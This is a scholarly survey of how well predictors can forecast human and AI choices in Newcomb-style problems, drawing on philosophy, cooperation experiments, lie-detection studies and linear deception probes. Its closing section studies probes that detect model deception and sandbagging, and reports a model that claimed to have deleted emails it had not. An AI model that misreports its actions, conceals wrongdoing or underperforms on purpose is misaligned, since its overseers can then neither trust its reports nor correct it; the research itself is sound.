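In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) describes his argument in terms of an avoider, a person who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. The avoider repeats the predictor's calculation, finds out what she predicts, and does something else. To succeed, he must have a free choice, know the relevant facts and laws, calculate reliably, and have enough time, memory and patience for the calculation. Lewis and Richardson note that Scriven meant his conclusion to hold even if physics is deterministic and the predictor knows everything relevant.

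Their reply is that the predictor and the avoider cannot both have enough time, because each must follow the other's reasoning to the end. She must work through his copy of her calculation to predict what he will do, and he must work through her model of him to defy her. Scriven's argument therefore shows that an avoider can defeat a predictor who calculates less than he does, but not that anyone is unpredictable to every predictor.

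A predictor may need only slightly more computing time than the person being predicted. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, cites a result that a single program, running in a number of steps proportional to n^2.0001, can simulate every program whose running time grows as n^2, where n is the size of the input. He concludes that limits on computation may stop people from predicting themselves, but cannot stop one person from predicting another. The predictor must keep her forecast from the other person until he has acted. She can still prove afterwards that she knew, by giving him the forecast beforehand in a sealed envelope or an encrypted message and letting him open it later.

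A forecast is harder to keep secret when the predictor has to act on it. *Unpredictability in Human Behavior* gives the example of an insurance agent who reads an applicant's driving record and turns him down. The applicant then knows what the agent expects of him. A driver who stops for a hitchhiker also reveals her forecast, as does a predictor who uses transparent boxes. Neal points out that in the transparent version, someone who takes both boxes when box B is full and only one when it is empty will make any forecast wrong, while someone who does the reverse will make any forecast right.

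The hitchhiker cannot do this, because the driver needs to know only what he would do if she picked him up. If he would refuse to pay in order to prove her wrong, the correct forecast is that he would not pay, so she leaves him in the desert and he never gets the chance to defy it. An avoider is therefore no harder for her to deal with than any other promise-breaker, if she can recognise him.

An agent might also work out the forecast for profit rather than to prove the predictor wrong. In discussions of policy-based theories, this is known as the *agent simulates predictor* problem. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has a much bigger computer than the predictor. It runs the predictor's procedure and learns what she has put in box B, as if the box were transparent. If the agent follows CDT or EDT, it takes both boxes.

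The predictor may be able to foresee this without following the agent's long calculation, because she only needs to know that agents of this kind work out her forecast and then take both boxes. So she leaves box B empty, and the agent calculates that it is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent too slow to run her procedure might have taken only box B and got the million. The extra computing power has made this agent poorer and, if anything, easier to predict. Her accuracy suffers only if she cannot tell which agents will do the calculation, or what they will do with the answer.

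### What a predictor could learn about a brain

Aaronson thinks the more serious obstacle is getting the information. He calls a system predictable if some physically possible technology could gather enough information about it, without destroying it, to give accurate probabilities for what it will do. Ordinary randomness does not make a system unpredictable in this sense. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physics gives the exact probability that it will decay in any given period.

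Quantum mechanics also limits prediction in a stronger way. The no-cloning theorem rules out any physical process that copies an unknown quantum state. Measuring a system in such a state reveals only a little about the state and destroys the rest of the information. If a person's decision depended on a state like this, a predictor might be unable to work out even the probability of each choice. Classical physics has no known comparable barrier.

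Whether decisions depend on such states is an open question. In a scenario Aaronson describes, the brain absorbs a single photon, which slightly shifts a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that control whether a nerve cell fires. The channel opens, the cell fires, others follow, and the person chooses differently. This would defeat every predictor only if the photon had no other visible effects from which a predictor could learn about it, and if its state did not come from an ordinary object that a predictor could have measured earlier, such as a laser in the next room.

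Photons left over from the early universe might partly meet these conditions. But a person deep in a mine would be shielded from them, and it would be strange if going underground made him predictable. Aaronson remains sceptical of the whole picture and thinks there is overwhelming evidence that the brain stores and processes information classically on a large scale. He claims only that nobody has yet ruled the picture out.

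He also asks whether a microscopic change takes seconds, hours or days to alter what the brain does. If it takes days, the change would hardly affect a driver's prediction of whether a traveller will keep a promise to pay tonight. Even if it takes seconds, a single photon is likely to change only decisions that were already finely balanced, so a traveller with a settled disposition to pay would probably pay either way.

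Neal accepts that the no-cloning theorem makes a perfect simulation of a person impossible. He thinks a good approximation is probably possible in principle, because thought may depend only on coarser features of the brain. For some people, though, he expects the simulation would quite often choose differently from the original. He describes this opinion as somewhat, but not highly, informed.

### Prediction by simulation

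Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail, together with the room he is sitting in, to be right 99.99 percent of the time. A predictor who sorts people into categories can do better by using more attributes, but eventually she is using details of a brain unlike any other, for which she has no comparable cases. Some people's choices also depend on small accidents, such as a memory surfacing at the right moment or a pencil lead breaking during a calculation.

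Aaronson reached a similar view independently. In his blog post, he imagines a participant whose mind wanders to a summer camp. The participant counts the letters in some names, gets an odd number, and decides to take one box. Because people can base the choice on anything, Aaronson calls the task of predicting it "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it reliably could predict everything else about the person. A commenter on the post objected that the predictor needs to know only which box someone will choose, and that choice may involve only a small part of the brain.

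The objection is a good one for most people, since few of them count letters. Suppose that a predictor without a simulation is always right about people with settled views, and can only guess about the 5 percent whose choice depends on accidents. She will be right 97.5 percent of the time. To reach 99.99 percent, she would need a population in which the choice depends on accidents for at most one person in 5,000. So the argument for simulation is persuasive for the last few percentage points of accuracy and much weaker below that. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, says that anyone who takes the paradox seriously should at least hint at another way to make such accurate predictions.

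Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. On this view, if the predictor uses a detailed enough simulation of the participant, the simulation is conscious and has the same thoughts as the original. Someone deliberating in front of the boxes therefore cannot tell whether he is the real participant or the simulation.

This matters because the simulation's choice is what decides whether there is money in box B. If he is the real participant, taking only box B costs him $1,000. If he is the simulation, taking only box B causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 there for the real one. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the average effect of taking one box is

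0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The choice might therefore cause a better result, so CDT recommends taking one box, as EDT does. With these prizes, the probability of being the simulation only has to be above 1 in 1,001.

The argument also applies to the hitchhiker. If the driver simulates the hitchhiker's arrival in town, a hitchhiker who sees the city cannot be sure that he is really there. Paying costs him $1,000 if he is really there, but gets his real self rescued if he is in the simulation. A CDT agent would then pay, although it would refuse to pay a driver who had based the prediction only on its facial expression.

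Neal assumes that the simulated person cares about the real one. A simulated person who cared only about himself would have nothing to gain, since the predictor will presumably end the simulation whatever he chooses. He should then decide as if he were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are almost identical to the real participant's. He also suggests that the participant might have already planned to give the money to charity, in which case the simulated and real participants would want the same thing.

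Nozick strengthened the case for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see inside them and would surely advise it. But Neal points out that a simulated participant may have no friend there. A friend who was there and understood the situation would recommend taking one box.

The argument can still hold despite mistakes. Suppose the simulation is nearly perfect, but a careless assistant fills the boxes wrongly 30 percent of the time. If the participant is the simulation, taking one box still raises the chance of a full box from 0.3 to 0.7, which is worth $400,000. But the simulation itself might go wrong, for example whenever someone thinks of a particular argument. A participant who has just thought of that argument then has reason to believe the predictor's record does not apply to him.

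Mackie's complaint is more plausible here. In the puzzle, the participant knows he is choosing after the predictor has filled the boxes, but someone who may be a simulation does not know this. Neal says that if this uncertainty breaks the rules, then a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. That would rule out only the puzzle, and someone who had such a predictor could still use it to decide whom to trust.

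### If the simulation is not conscious

People who reject functionalism can avoid Neal's conclusion by holding that a computer could reproduce everything a person does without having any experience, which would make the simulation a philosophical zombie. On that view, the participant knows that he is conscious, so he can infer that he is real rather than simulated. Neal grants that the prediction should then count as a sophisticated version of prediction by category, for which he advises taking both boxes.

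But the simulation reproduces the participant's reasoning, whether or not it has any experience. If he argues that he is conscious, therefore real, and therefore better off with both boxes, the simulation will go through the same steps and take both, so the predictor will leave box B empty. The objection removes CDT's reason for taking one box, but it does not make the predictor less accurate. Before the prediction, the participant still has good reason to become someone who takes one box.

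### Choosing at random

Anyone with a source of truly random numbers can limit a predictor's accuracy. If he takes one box with probability p, no forecast can be right more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. For a fair coin, that is half the time. Randomising only in one's head is less effective. Neal imagines someone who takes one box if the digits of his phone number add up to an even number. The answer surprises him, but it would not surprise a predictor who was simulating his thoughts.

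How much an agent gains by randomising depends on how the predictor responds. Nozick's predictor penalises randomising by leaving box B empty, and Aaronson's makes it pointless by filling box B with probability p, the agent's own probability of taking only that box. But if the predictor fills box B for everyone who is more likely than not to take only that box, the agent does best by setting p just above one half. With p at 0.51, the agent always finds the million and also takes the $1,000 in 49 percent of cases, for an average of $1,000,490. This rule gives people reason to keep their word only slightly more than half the time, and the predictor must require a higher p if she wants them to keep it more often.

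Neal found that randomising can also be best when the predictor relies on several imperfect simulations. She runs three, each with its own random choices, and goes with the majority. If every version of the participant takes one box with probability p, the chance of a majority for one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant gets $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it comes to $1,000,000.08. He gains from an occasional refusal because it takes two simulated refusals to empty the box, and when refusals are rare, two of them hardly ever happen together.

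An eight-cent gain is a small incentive, but the gain grows as the smaller prize increases. If box A held $500,000, the best p would be about 0.91 and the average payout about $1,022,000, which is $22,000 more than from always taking one box. The predictor would then be right only about 89 percent of the time, because people gain from being slightly unreliable under her method. If she ran a single simulation, each increase in p would raise the chance of a full box by the same amount, and it would be best to take one box every time with either amount in box A.

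### When the agent is a program

Some of these obstacles are much smaller for an AI that runs on an ordinary digital computer. Neal notes that such computers allow exact copying by design, despite the quantum physics of their components. If the program's surroundings are digital too, the predictor can run a copy in the same surroundings on a faster machine and see what it does before the original has to choose. (With a human, she would need either an extremely fast simulation or some way of slowing down time for him. Neal observes that strong gravity would do this, though it is "utterly impractical".)

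| Obstacle | Human agent | Program on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the agent | Far beyond current technology, and never exact | Routine and exact |
| Reproducing its surroundings | She must simulate the whole room | Easy if all its inputs are digital and known, but not if it has a live camera |
| Random choices | A physical device can defeat her | She can copy a random-number program and its starting value, but not the future output of a physical device |
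| Agents that work out her forecast | The agent must calculate more than she does | The same |

The copy shows only what the program will do with the inputs she gives it. If the real situation differs from those inputs, she has to judge whether the difference matters, as she would with a person.

Neal does not count this as the standard Newcomb problem, and he is not sure the right decision is the same for a program as for a human. He asks whether two identical runs of a program would contain one conscious being or two, and whether the answer would change if one computer did every step twice to catch errors. Without an answer, it is hard to say what probability a program should give to being the copy. With Newcomb's usual prizes, though, a CDT program that cares about the original's winnings has reason to take one box if it puts that probability above about one in a thousand.

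### A predictor who is right 60 percent of the time

Hardly any of this affects a predictor who is right 60 percent of the time. Mackie was discussing a highly accurate predictor, and a quantum effect that only matters for finely balanced decisions would leave most decisions as predictable as before. Avoiders and people who toss coins would lower her score, but only a great many of them would make 60 percent unattainable. If a tenth of the population falsified every forecast about themselves, she could still reach 60 percent by being right about two thirds of the rest. If half the population tossed fair coins, she would need to be right about 70 percent of the others.

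Aaronson considers it obvious that human decisions are somewhat predictable. Otherwise, he says, advertisers, salespeople and seducers would have nothing to exploit, and nobody could talk about a person's character. He expects that a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time would seem uncanny or a threat to free will, but that one who is right 51 percent of the time would not, and he sets no threshold between the two.

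Wolpert and Benford's result applies at 60 percent accuracy, as at any accuracy above one half, but it requires only that forecasts and choices be correlated. Neal's category predictor achieves this correlation using only statistics.

Such a predictor doesn't need to simulate anyone, so a participant who knows how she works has no reason to suspect that he is a simulation. Once she has made her prediction, CDT therefore again recommends taking both boxes. Her accuracy can still give people a reason to become trustworthy before she predicts, if her forecasts respond to the change and she acts on them. Under those conditions, 60 percent accuracy is enough for a hitchhiker to benefit from being someone who pays, as long as the price is less than a third of what the ride is worth to him.

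## How well people can be predicted

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that people's emotions reveal their character well enough for honesty to be an advantage. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating is less likely to cheat. His capacity for guilt also shows in his face and voice, where it is hard to fake, so other people can recognise him and choose him as a partner. He gives up whatever he could have gained by cheating, but he gets opportunities that people without a conscience miss. In terms of the trust rates, Frank claims that emotions raise q1 well above q0 without anyone planning it.

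Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, explain the main objection. If a sign of honesty wins people trust, cheats would benefit from having it. They may find it hard to produce at first, but any mutation that let them produce it as easily as honest people do would spread, and the sign would stop being informative. Biologists call such signs green beards, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one, although a carrier who grew the beard without helping anyone would do best.

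Frank expected such mimics to appear and thought they would coexist with honest people. When nearly everyone is honest, looking closely at a stranger isn't worth the trouble, so mimics do well. When mimics are common, people look harder and honest people find each other again. The theory therefore predicts that people are partly readable, but finding out how readable takes experiments. If an agent gives something up only when trusted, its promise can bind as long as what it gives up is worth less than 1 − q0/q1 of the benefit. This limit lets us compare very different kinds of predictor.

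### Guessing who will cooperate

Frank tested his idea with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Students who had never met talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the promises. In each game, both players got $2 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Each of the 99 students also predicted what both partners would do, making 198 predictions in all.

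The students cooperated in about 74 percent of their choices. Of those whom others expected to cooperate, 81 percent cooperated, and of those whom others expected to defect, 57 percent defected. So the students expected cooperation from about 89 percent of the people who cooperated with them and about 60 percent of those who defected. A predictor with these trust rates could make promises binding if keeping them meant giving up no more than a third of their benefit.

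Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined them with the original and two other replications, by Brosig (2002) and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player expects cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that he expects it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means that he is guessing. If the ratio is θ, the most expensive promise that the predictor can bind costs this share of the benefit:

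(1 − q0)(1 − 1/θ)

At the same odds ratio, a predictor who trusts more defectors has a lower limit. The table assumes that players expect half of the defectors to cooperate.

| Experiment | People | Minutes of conversation | Odds ratio | Most expensive promise, as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 | 2.58 | 31% |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 25 | 0.90 | None |
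| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 30 | 2.19 | 27% |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 10 to 20 | 4.00 | 38% |
| All six experiments | 702 | 10 to 30 | 2.19 | 27% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the combined odds ratio runs from 1.34 to 3.57, which corresponds to limits between 13 and 36 percent. The true limit is probably in the lower part of this range, because players expected more cooperation than they got. If they trusted 60 percent of defectors, as in the 1993 experiment, the combined limit would be 22 percent. But the analysis left out players who had announced they would defect. Their partners always predicted them correctly, so including them would have raised the estimate.

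The experiments' results also vary more than chance would explain. The one failure had the largest groups, with up to four people, so the players may have had too little contact with each partner. The third experiment by Sparks and colleagues has the highest odds ratio in the table, and its players knew their partners would learn their choices. Knowing a partner beforehand did not reliably improve predictions. The few acquainted pairs in Brosig's experiment predicted each other perfectly, but those in the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues were right 70 percent of the time, below the 74.5 percent expected by chance.

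People predict others much less accurately when they don't know that a game is coming. Manson and colleagues had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes and then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. Each could keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive double. The students gave the money away in 66 percent of cases. They earned a dollar for each correct guess about who would do so, but their guesses were no better than chance. Other students watched the conversations on video, and their guesses did not agree with those of the participants or with one another. Four gestures that earlier research had linked to untrustworthiness (crossing the arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or the face) did not predict who would keep the money.

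The hitchhiker is more like the students who knew what was coming, because he and the driver are discussing the act she needs to predict. But this also lets a cheat prepare, and he may be more convincing than an honest person. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a set of experiments in which people were more likely to reject partners who intended to cooperate than partners who intended to defect. With such predictors, q0 is higher than q1, and an agent would have no reason to be honest even if honesty required no sacrifice.

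### Whether readable people do better

A predictor can do better than chance and still be too inaccurate to make cooperation worthwhile. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found that people could predict choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than those who cooperated when they expected cooperation in return. They concluded that evolution would favour the selfish players.

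The figures from 1993 suggest the same. Cooperating cost a player $1, and a partner's cooperation was worth $2 to him. If partners had cooperated exactly when they expected cooperation, cooperators would have averaged $1.78 and defectors $2.19. The players chose at the same time, so a cooperator paid the $1 even when his partner defected. Cooperation would therefore have earned more only if the difference between the trust rates had exceeded 0.5, and it was about 0.29.

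Frank (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, replied to Fehr and Fischbacher. He holds that a theory may assume motives beyond self-interest only if it can plausibly show that those motives do not leave people worse off in competition. By that standard, he cannot accept that honest people earn less. But a difference of 0.29 would be enough to keep them from earning less if cooperating cost less than 29 percent of what a partner's cooperation was worth. The game set the cost at half, a greater sacrifice than many everyday favours require. In ordinary life people can also refuse to deal with someone they distrust, whereas these players had to play with whoever was in their group. The experiments therefore count against Frank's theory mainly for promises that require a large sacrifice to keep.

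All these comparisons are between different people, so they don't show whether a predictor would notice if one person became honest. Manson and colleagues found that students from wealthier neighbourhoods cooperated more. A predictor could use this to choose partners, but someone from a poor neighbourhood could not change the prediction about her by becoming more cooperative. Slepian and Ames (2016) suggest that people whose faces look untrustworthy may come to behave as others expect after a lifetime of suspicion. If so, a predictor that judged such a man by his face could be right about him, but it would still distrust him if he changed.

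Evidence on appearance is mixed. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, found that photographs are of little use for identifying cooperators. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed students just before they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked people around the world to guess their choices. The guesses were better than chance. For the second round, the guessers could also see each student's first-round choice, which a student can change by acting differently.

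### Detecting lies

When players can discuss a game beforehand, as Manson and colleagues point out, the task of spotting defectors becomes one of spotting liars. Psychologists have studied this task far more. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 reports, with more than 24,000 judges who had no training or equipment. On average they accepted 61 percent of true statements and 53 percent of lies, and were right 54 percent of the time. If those were a predictor's trust rates, the limit would be

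1 − 0.53/0.61 = 0.13

An average judge is a poor predictor by the standards of the philosophical examples, but is good enough for some of them. A hitchhiker who values his life at $1,000,000 would have reason to be honest with a driver who is an average judge as long as she asked for less than about $131,000, and in the usual story she asks for $1,000.

These experiments are in one respect more informative to an agent than the cooperation experiments, because the researchers usually decide who lies. Judges' different reactions to lies and truths therefore come from the lying itself, not from differences between honest and dishonest people, and the gap between the two rates is closer to a measure of sensitivity. However, someone who lies because a psychologist asked him to has little reason to feel guilty, and Frank's theory relies on guilt. Liars with more at stake might be easier to read,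 though honest people who fear they won't be believed can also look nervous.

A more basic problem is that a lie detector judges whether someone means what he says now, while the driver needs to know what he will do later. Some people promise sincerely and change their minds when it is time to pay. Suppose everyone who would pay is sincere at the roadside, and so are half of those who would not. The average judge accepts 61 percent of the sincere promise-breakers and 53 percent of the insincere ones, so q0 is 0.57. The limit falls from 13 percent of the benefit to less than 7 percent.

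Better lie detection can't remove this error. With the same mixture of travellers, a driver who detected lies perfectly would believe every future payer and half of the future defaulters, so she could support a price of at most half the benefit. If she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy, the limit is about 99 percent of the benefit when sincerity always lasts, but only about 49.5 percent with this mixture. To do better, she would have to find out whether the traveller's intention will last, as Ekman tries to do in Yudkowsky's version of the story.

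### Signals from the brain

Hardly anyone can control their brain activity directly, so predicting from brain recordings might avoid the problem of performance. In *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain*, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) scanned 14 people who pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Activity in the front of the brain predicted which button a person would press with about 60 percent accuracy, up to about ten seconds before the person was aware of deciding.

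A predictor with that accuracy, both for people who would keep a promise and for people who would break it, could bind promises that cost up to a third of their benefit. But a person pressing buttons has no reason to prefer left or right, so a slight bias in brain activity may decide the choice. Someone deciding whether to pay a debt has reasons on both sides and may reconsider. The researchers also trained their software on many earlier presses by the same person. To do the same, a driver would need recordings of the traveller keeping and breaking many promises.

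Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, nevertheless proposed using such a signal to build a working Newcomb predictor. The signal is the readiness potential, a build-up of electrical activity that precedes a voluntary movement. Electrodes on the scalp detect it about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to move. Slezak suggested connecting the electrodes to a computer that would use that interval to either put the million in the opaque box or leave it empty. He thinks Newcomb's problem has no right answer, because it asks people to take a prediction of their own choice into account while they are still choosing. He expected the apparatus to let them experience this for themselves.

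The connection would be harder to make than he implied by calling it "a trivial matter". A readiness potential shows mainly that a movement is coming, and the computer would also have to identify which movement. One way to do this would be to have people use a different hand for each option and compare activity on the two sides of the brain.

Neal objects that allowing less than half a second between the prediction and the choice is "ridiculous". A participant in Newcomb's problem is supposed to have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. With Slezak's apparatus, nearly all the thinking comes before the reading and can affect it. A CDT agent would therefore have a causal reason to settle on one box and let the movement begin, so the apparatus would not produce the usual conflict between the theories.

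People can still cancel a movement during part of the remaining half-second. In *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements*, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) had people play a game against a computer that monitored their readiness potentials. When it detected one, it showed a stop signal, and players tried to cancel the movement they were about to make. They could do so only if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. The early part of a readiness potential therefore does not settle what a person will do, and a predictor who waits until it is settled has about 200 milliseconds left before the movement.

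That would be useless to the hitchhiker's driver. She needs to predict whether he will pay in town, and by the time his brain begins to prepare that movement, she has already driven him there. She needs a sign that is present at the roadside and lasts the whole journey, and neither experiment tested for one.

### Computer models of people

Computer models can use much more information about a person than a driver can gather at the roadside. In *Predicting Human Cooperation*, Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) built a statistical model from data on many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. It predicts a player's first move from the payoffs and other features of the game, and later moves from the history of play as well. The first-move prediction is the same for every player in a given game, so it gives no individual a reason to cooperate, though it may accurately estimate how many people will.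 Later predictions can depend on what a player has done, so a player who wants others to trust him next time has the ordinary incentive to keep a good reputation.

Language models can make predictions about a particular person from what he says about himself. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person would. It matched about 69 percent of their answers to a long-running national survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only about 81 percent of their earlier answers.

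These percentages cannot be converted into a limit on how accurately we can predict whether people will keep promises, because the questions were mostly about attitudes and had several possible answers. But if a person's disposition to pay may change within two weeks, even a perfect reading of it today will sometimes give the wrong forecast. A model that relies on interviews also has the same weakness as a human judge, because a cheat can describe himself as honest.

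In Shafir and Tversky's experiment on actual choices in Newcomb's problem, the rule they fitted to participants' earlier answers had trust rates of about 0.70 and 0.29. A predictor with the same rates could bind a hitchhiker to pay up to 59 percent of the benefit. This limit is higher than any from the cooperation experiments, but it is probably an overestimate because Shafir and Tversky did not test the rule on new people.

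### An AI that only claims to predict

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied how people behave when they believe an AI can predict them. Its four experiments, with 1,305 people, used versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor was supposedly an AI. In the main version, box A held $1 and box B held either $3 or nothing. The participants learned nothing about the AI's accuracy, and in fact it made no predictions.

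In the first experiment, 41 percent of participants took only box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel decided what was in the box. In the second, 42 to 45 percent took only box B with the AI and about 15 percent with a random device. Some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, summed up their personality, and told them that it knew what they would do next. They were no more likely to take only box B than people who had only read that an AI was involved.

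Across the two experiments, about 43 percent of the people facing the AI took one box, and each of them gave up a dollar by doing so. This reduced the group's average earnings by 10.7 percent if box B was always full and by 42.9 percent if it was always empty.

Naito and Shirado think that the AI led people to treat their own choice as evidence of the prediction, as in EDT. The participants' stated beliefs only partly support this. On average, they expected the AI to be right about 62 percent of the time. Because the visible prize was worth a third of the hidden one, taking one box is better under EDT only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. If the AI were right 62 percent of the time about both choices, one-boxers would expect $1.86 and two-boxers $2.14. Some participants no doubt expected the AI to be more accurate than the average participant did, but those who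 took one box did not rate its accuracy significantly higher than those who took both. Naito and Shirado conclude that belief in the AI's accuracy does not fully explain the choice. They suggest that one-boxers also tend to act as they expect themselves to act.

Shafir and Tversky's participants had a better reason to take one box. The experimenters told them, falsely, that 92 percent of one-boxers had found the large prize, compared with 17 percent of two-boxers. The visible prize was also worth only about 8 percent of the hidden one. Evidential decision theory (EDT) clearly recommends taking one box on those figures, and 65 percent of participants did.

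The effect also occurs when the predictor is a human. In a third experiment, Naito and Shirado described everyday situations of the same form. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job by predicting whether he will interview elsewhere, and another firm has just invited him to an interview. Across all the situations, 10.6 percent of people chose the equivalent of one box when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had, and 36.6 percent when a human expert had.

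In the last experiment, participants played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction after each one. For half of them the AI always predicted one box, and for the other half it always predicted two. Fewer people in the second group took one box as the rounds went on, though 30.6 percent still did in the final round. This raised the AI's overall accuracy from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although its predictions never changed. Someone who saw only the accuracy might have thought the AI was learning to predict people. But within each group, one-boxers and two-boxers had the same chance of finding the $3, so the AI could not have bound anyone to give up any money.

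## What can be read from an AI's internal states

An overseer can examine an AI's internal states in a way that no driver can examine a hitchhiker's. A language model processes text in small units called tokens, and at each token every layer of the model computes a list of often thousands of numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs the model can record these exactly and without disturbing it, whereas a brain scanner picks up only coarse signals from large groups of nerve cells. But nobody designed the activations to be legible, so an overseer who wants to know whether a model will keep its word has to work out which patterns matter. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property from the activations.

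### How a probe works

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) built probes that forecast the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, before it wrote anything. One probe forecast whether the model would answer a question or decline. They gave the model many questions, recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token of each question, and then let it respond. They could label each recording automatically by checking whether the model had declined.

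The labelled examples collected for a probe determine what it will measure. A probe trained on examples labelled "declined" and "answered" measures declining, but one trained on examples labelled "honest" and "deceptive" measures whatever distinguishes the examples that somebody put in those two groups, which may or may not be deception.

To train the probe, a program finds a weight for each number in the activations. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

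score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The score estimates the probability that a case with given activations has the label, assuming the label is as common as it was in the training examples. If half of those examples were deceptive but only one in a thousand real responses is, the scores will be far too high. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gets the weights more simply, by subtracting the average activations before a model answers no from the average before it answers yes. It then checks how closely a new case's activations point in the direction of that difference.

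An overseer needs a threshold score to decide whether to trust the model. She can score a separate set of honest responses and choose the level that 99 percent of them stay below. This estimates q1, the chance that she trusts an honest model. Ashok and May instead found the confidence level at which the probe was right 90 percent of the time, and had it make no forecast below that level.

Finally, she tests the probe on new responses. The share of deceptive responses that score below the threshold estimates q0. Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. It is 0.5 for a probe that scores at random and 1 for a perfect probe. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not determine either trust rate.

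If the probe flags a fraction α of honest responses and a fraction δ of deceptive ones, then q1 = 1 − α and q0 = 1 − δ, and the limit on what a hitchhiker's promise can cost, 1 − q0/q1, becomes

1 − (1 − δ)/(1 − α)

A probe that passes 99 percent of honest responses and 5 percent of deceptive ones could therefore make a promise binding even if keeping it meant sacrificing up to about 95 percent of the benefit it brings. With an average human judge of lies, the limit is 13 percent. The 95 percent limit applies only if the probe has the same pass rates when predicting whether the AI will later keep its promise.

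### Probes for deception

Some probes come close to these rates. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model the same factual statements under two instructions, to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a probe to tell which instruction the model had received. The probe also detected other kinds of deception, such as concealing insider trading. Shire and Kim (2026) report in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that, on one dataset, a threshold that flagged 1 percent of control responses missed 4 percent of deceptive ones, which gives a limit of 96 percent.

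The choice of control responses affects this figure. An agent needs to know how often the probe would pass it if it were honest in the same situation where it could have lied. If the control responses come from less suspicious situations, q1 will look better than it is. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

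Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. The average AUROC was 0.689, and it rose only to 0.797 when they picked the best pair of instructions for each set after seeing the results. The AUROC was 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, hardly better than guessing, and 0.374 for a set in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned, worse than guessing. When they trained a separate probe on each set, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contained the information, but a probe trained on one kind of deception often failed to detect another.

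If honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.993, a threshold that flags 1 percent of honest responses would catch about 87 percent of deceptive ones. With an AUROC of 0.689 and the same false-positive rate, it would catch about 5 percent, and the limit for a promise would be 4 percent of the benefit.

Real scores can be much harder to work with than scores that follow a bell curve. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI models carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment accounts under pressures such as a notice from a manager or a corrupted file. Another AI compared each model's reports with the record of its actions. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any of the emails it was supposed to, and reported that it had deleted them all.

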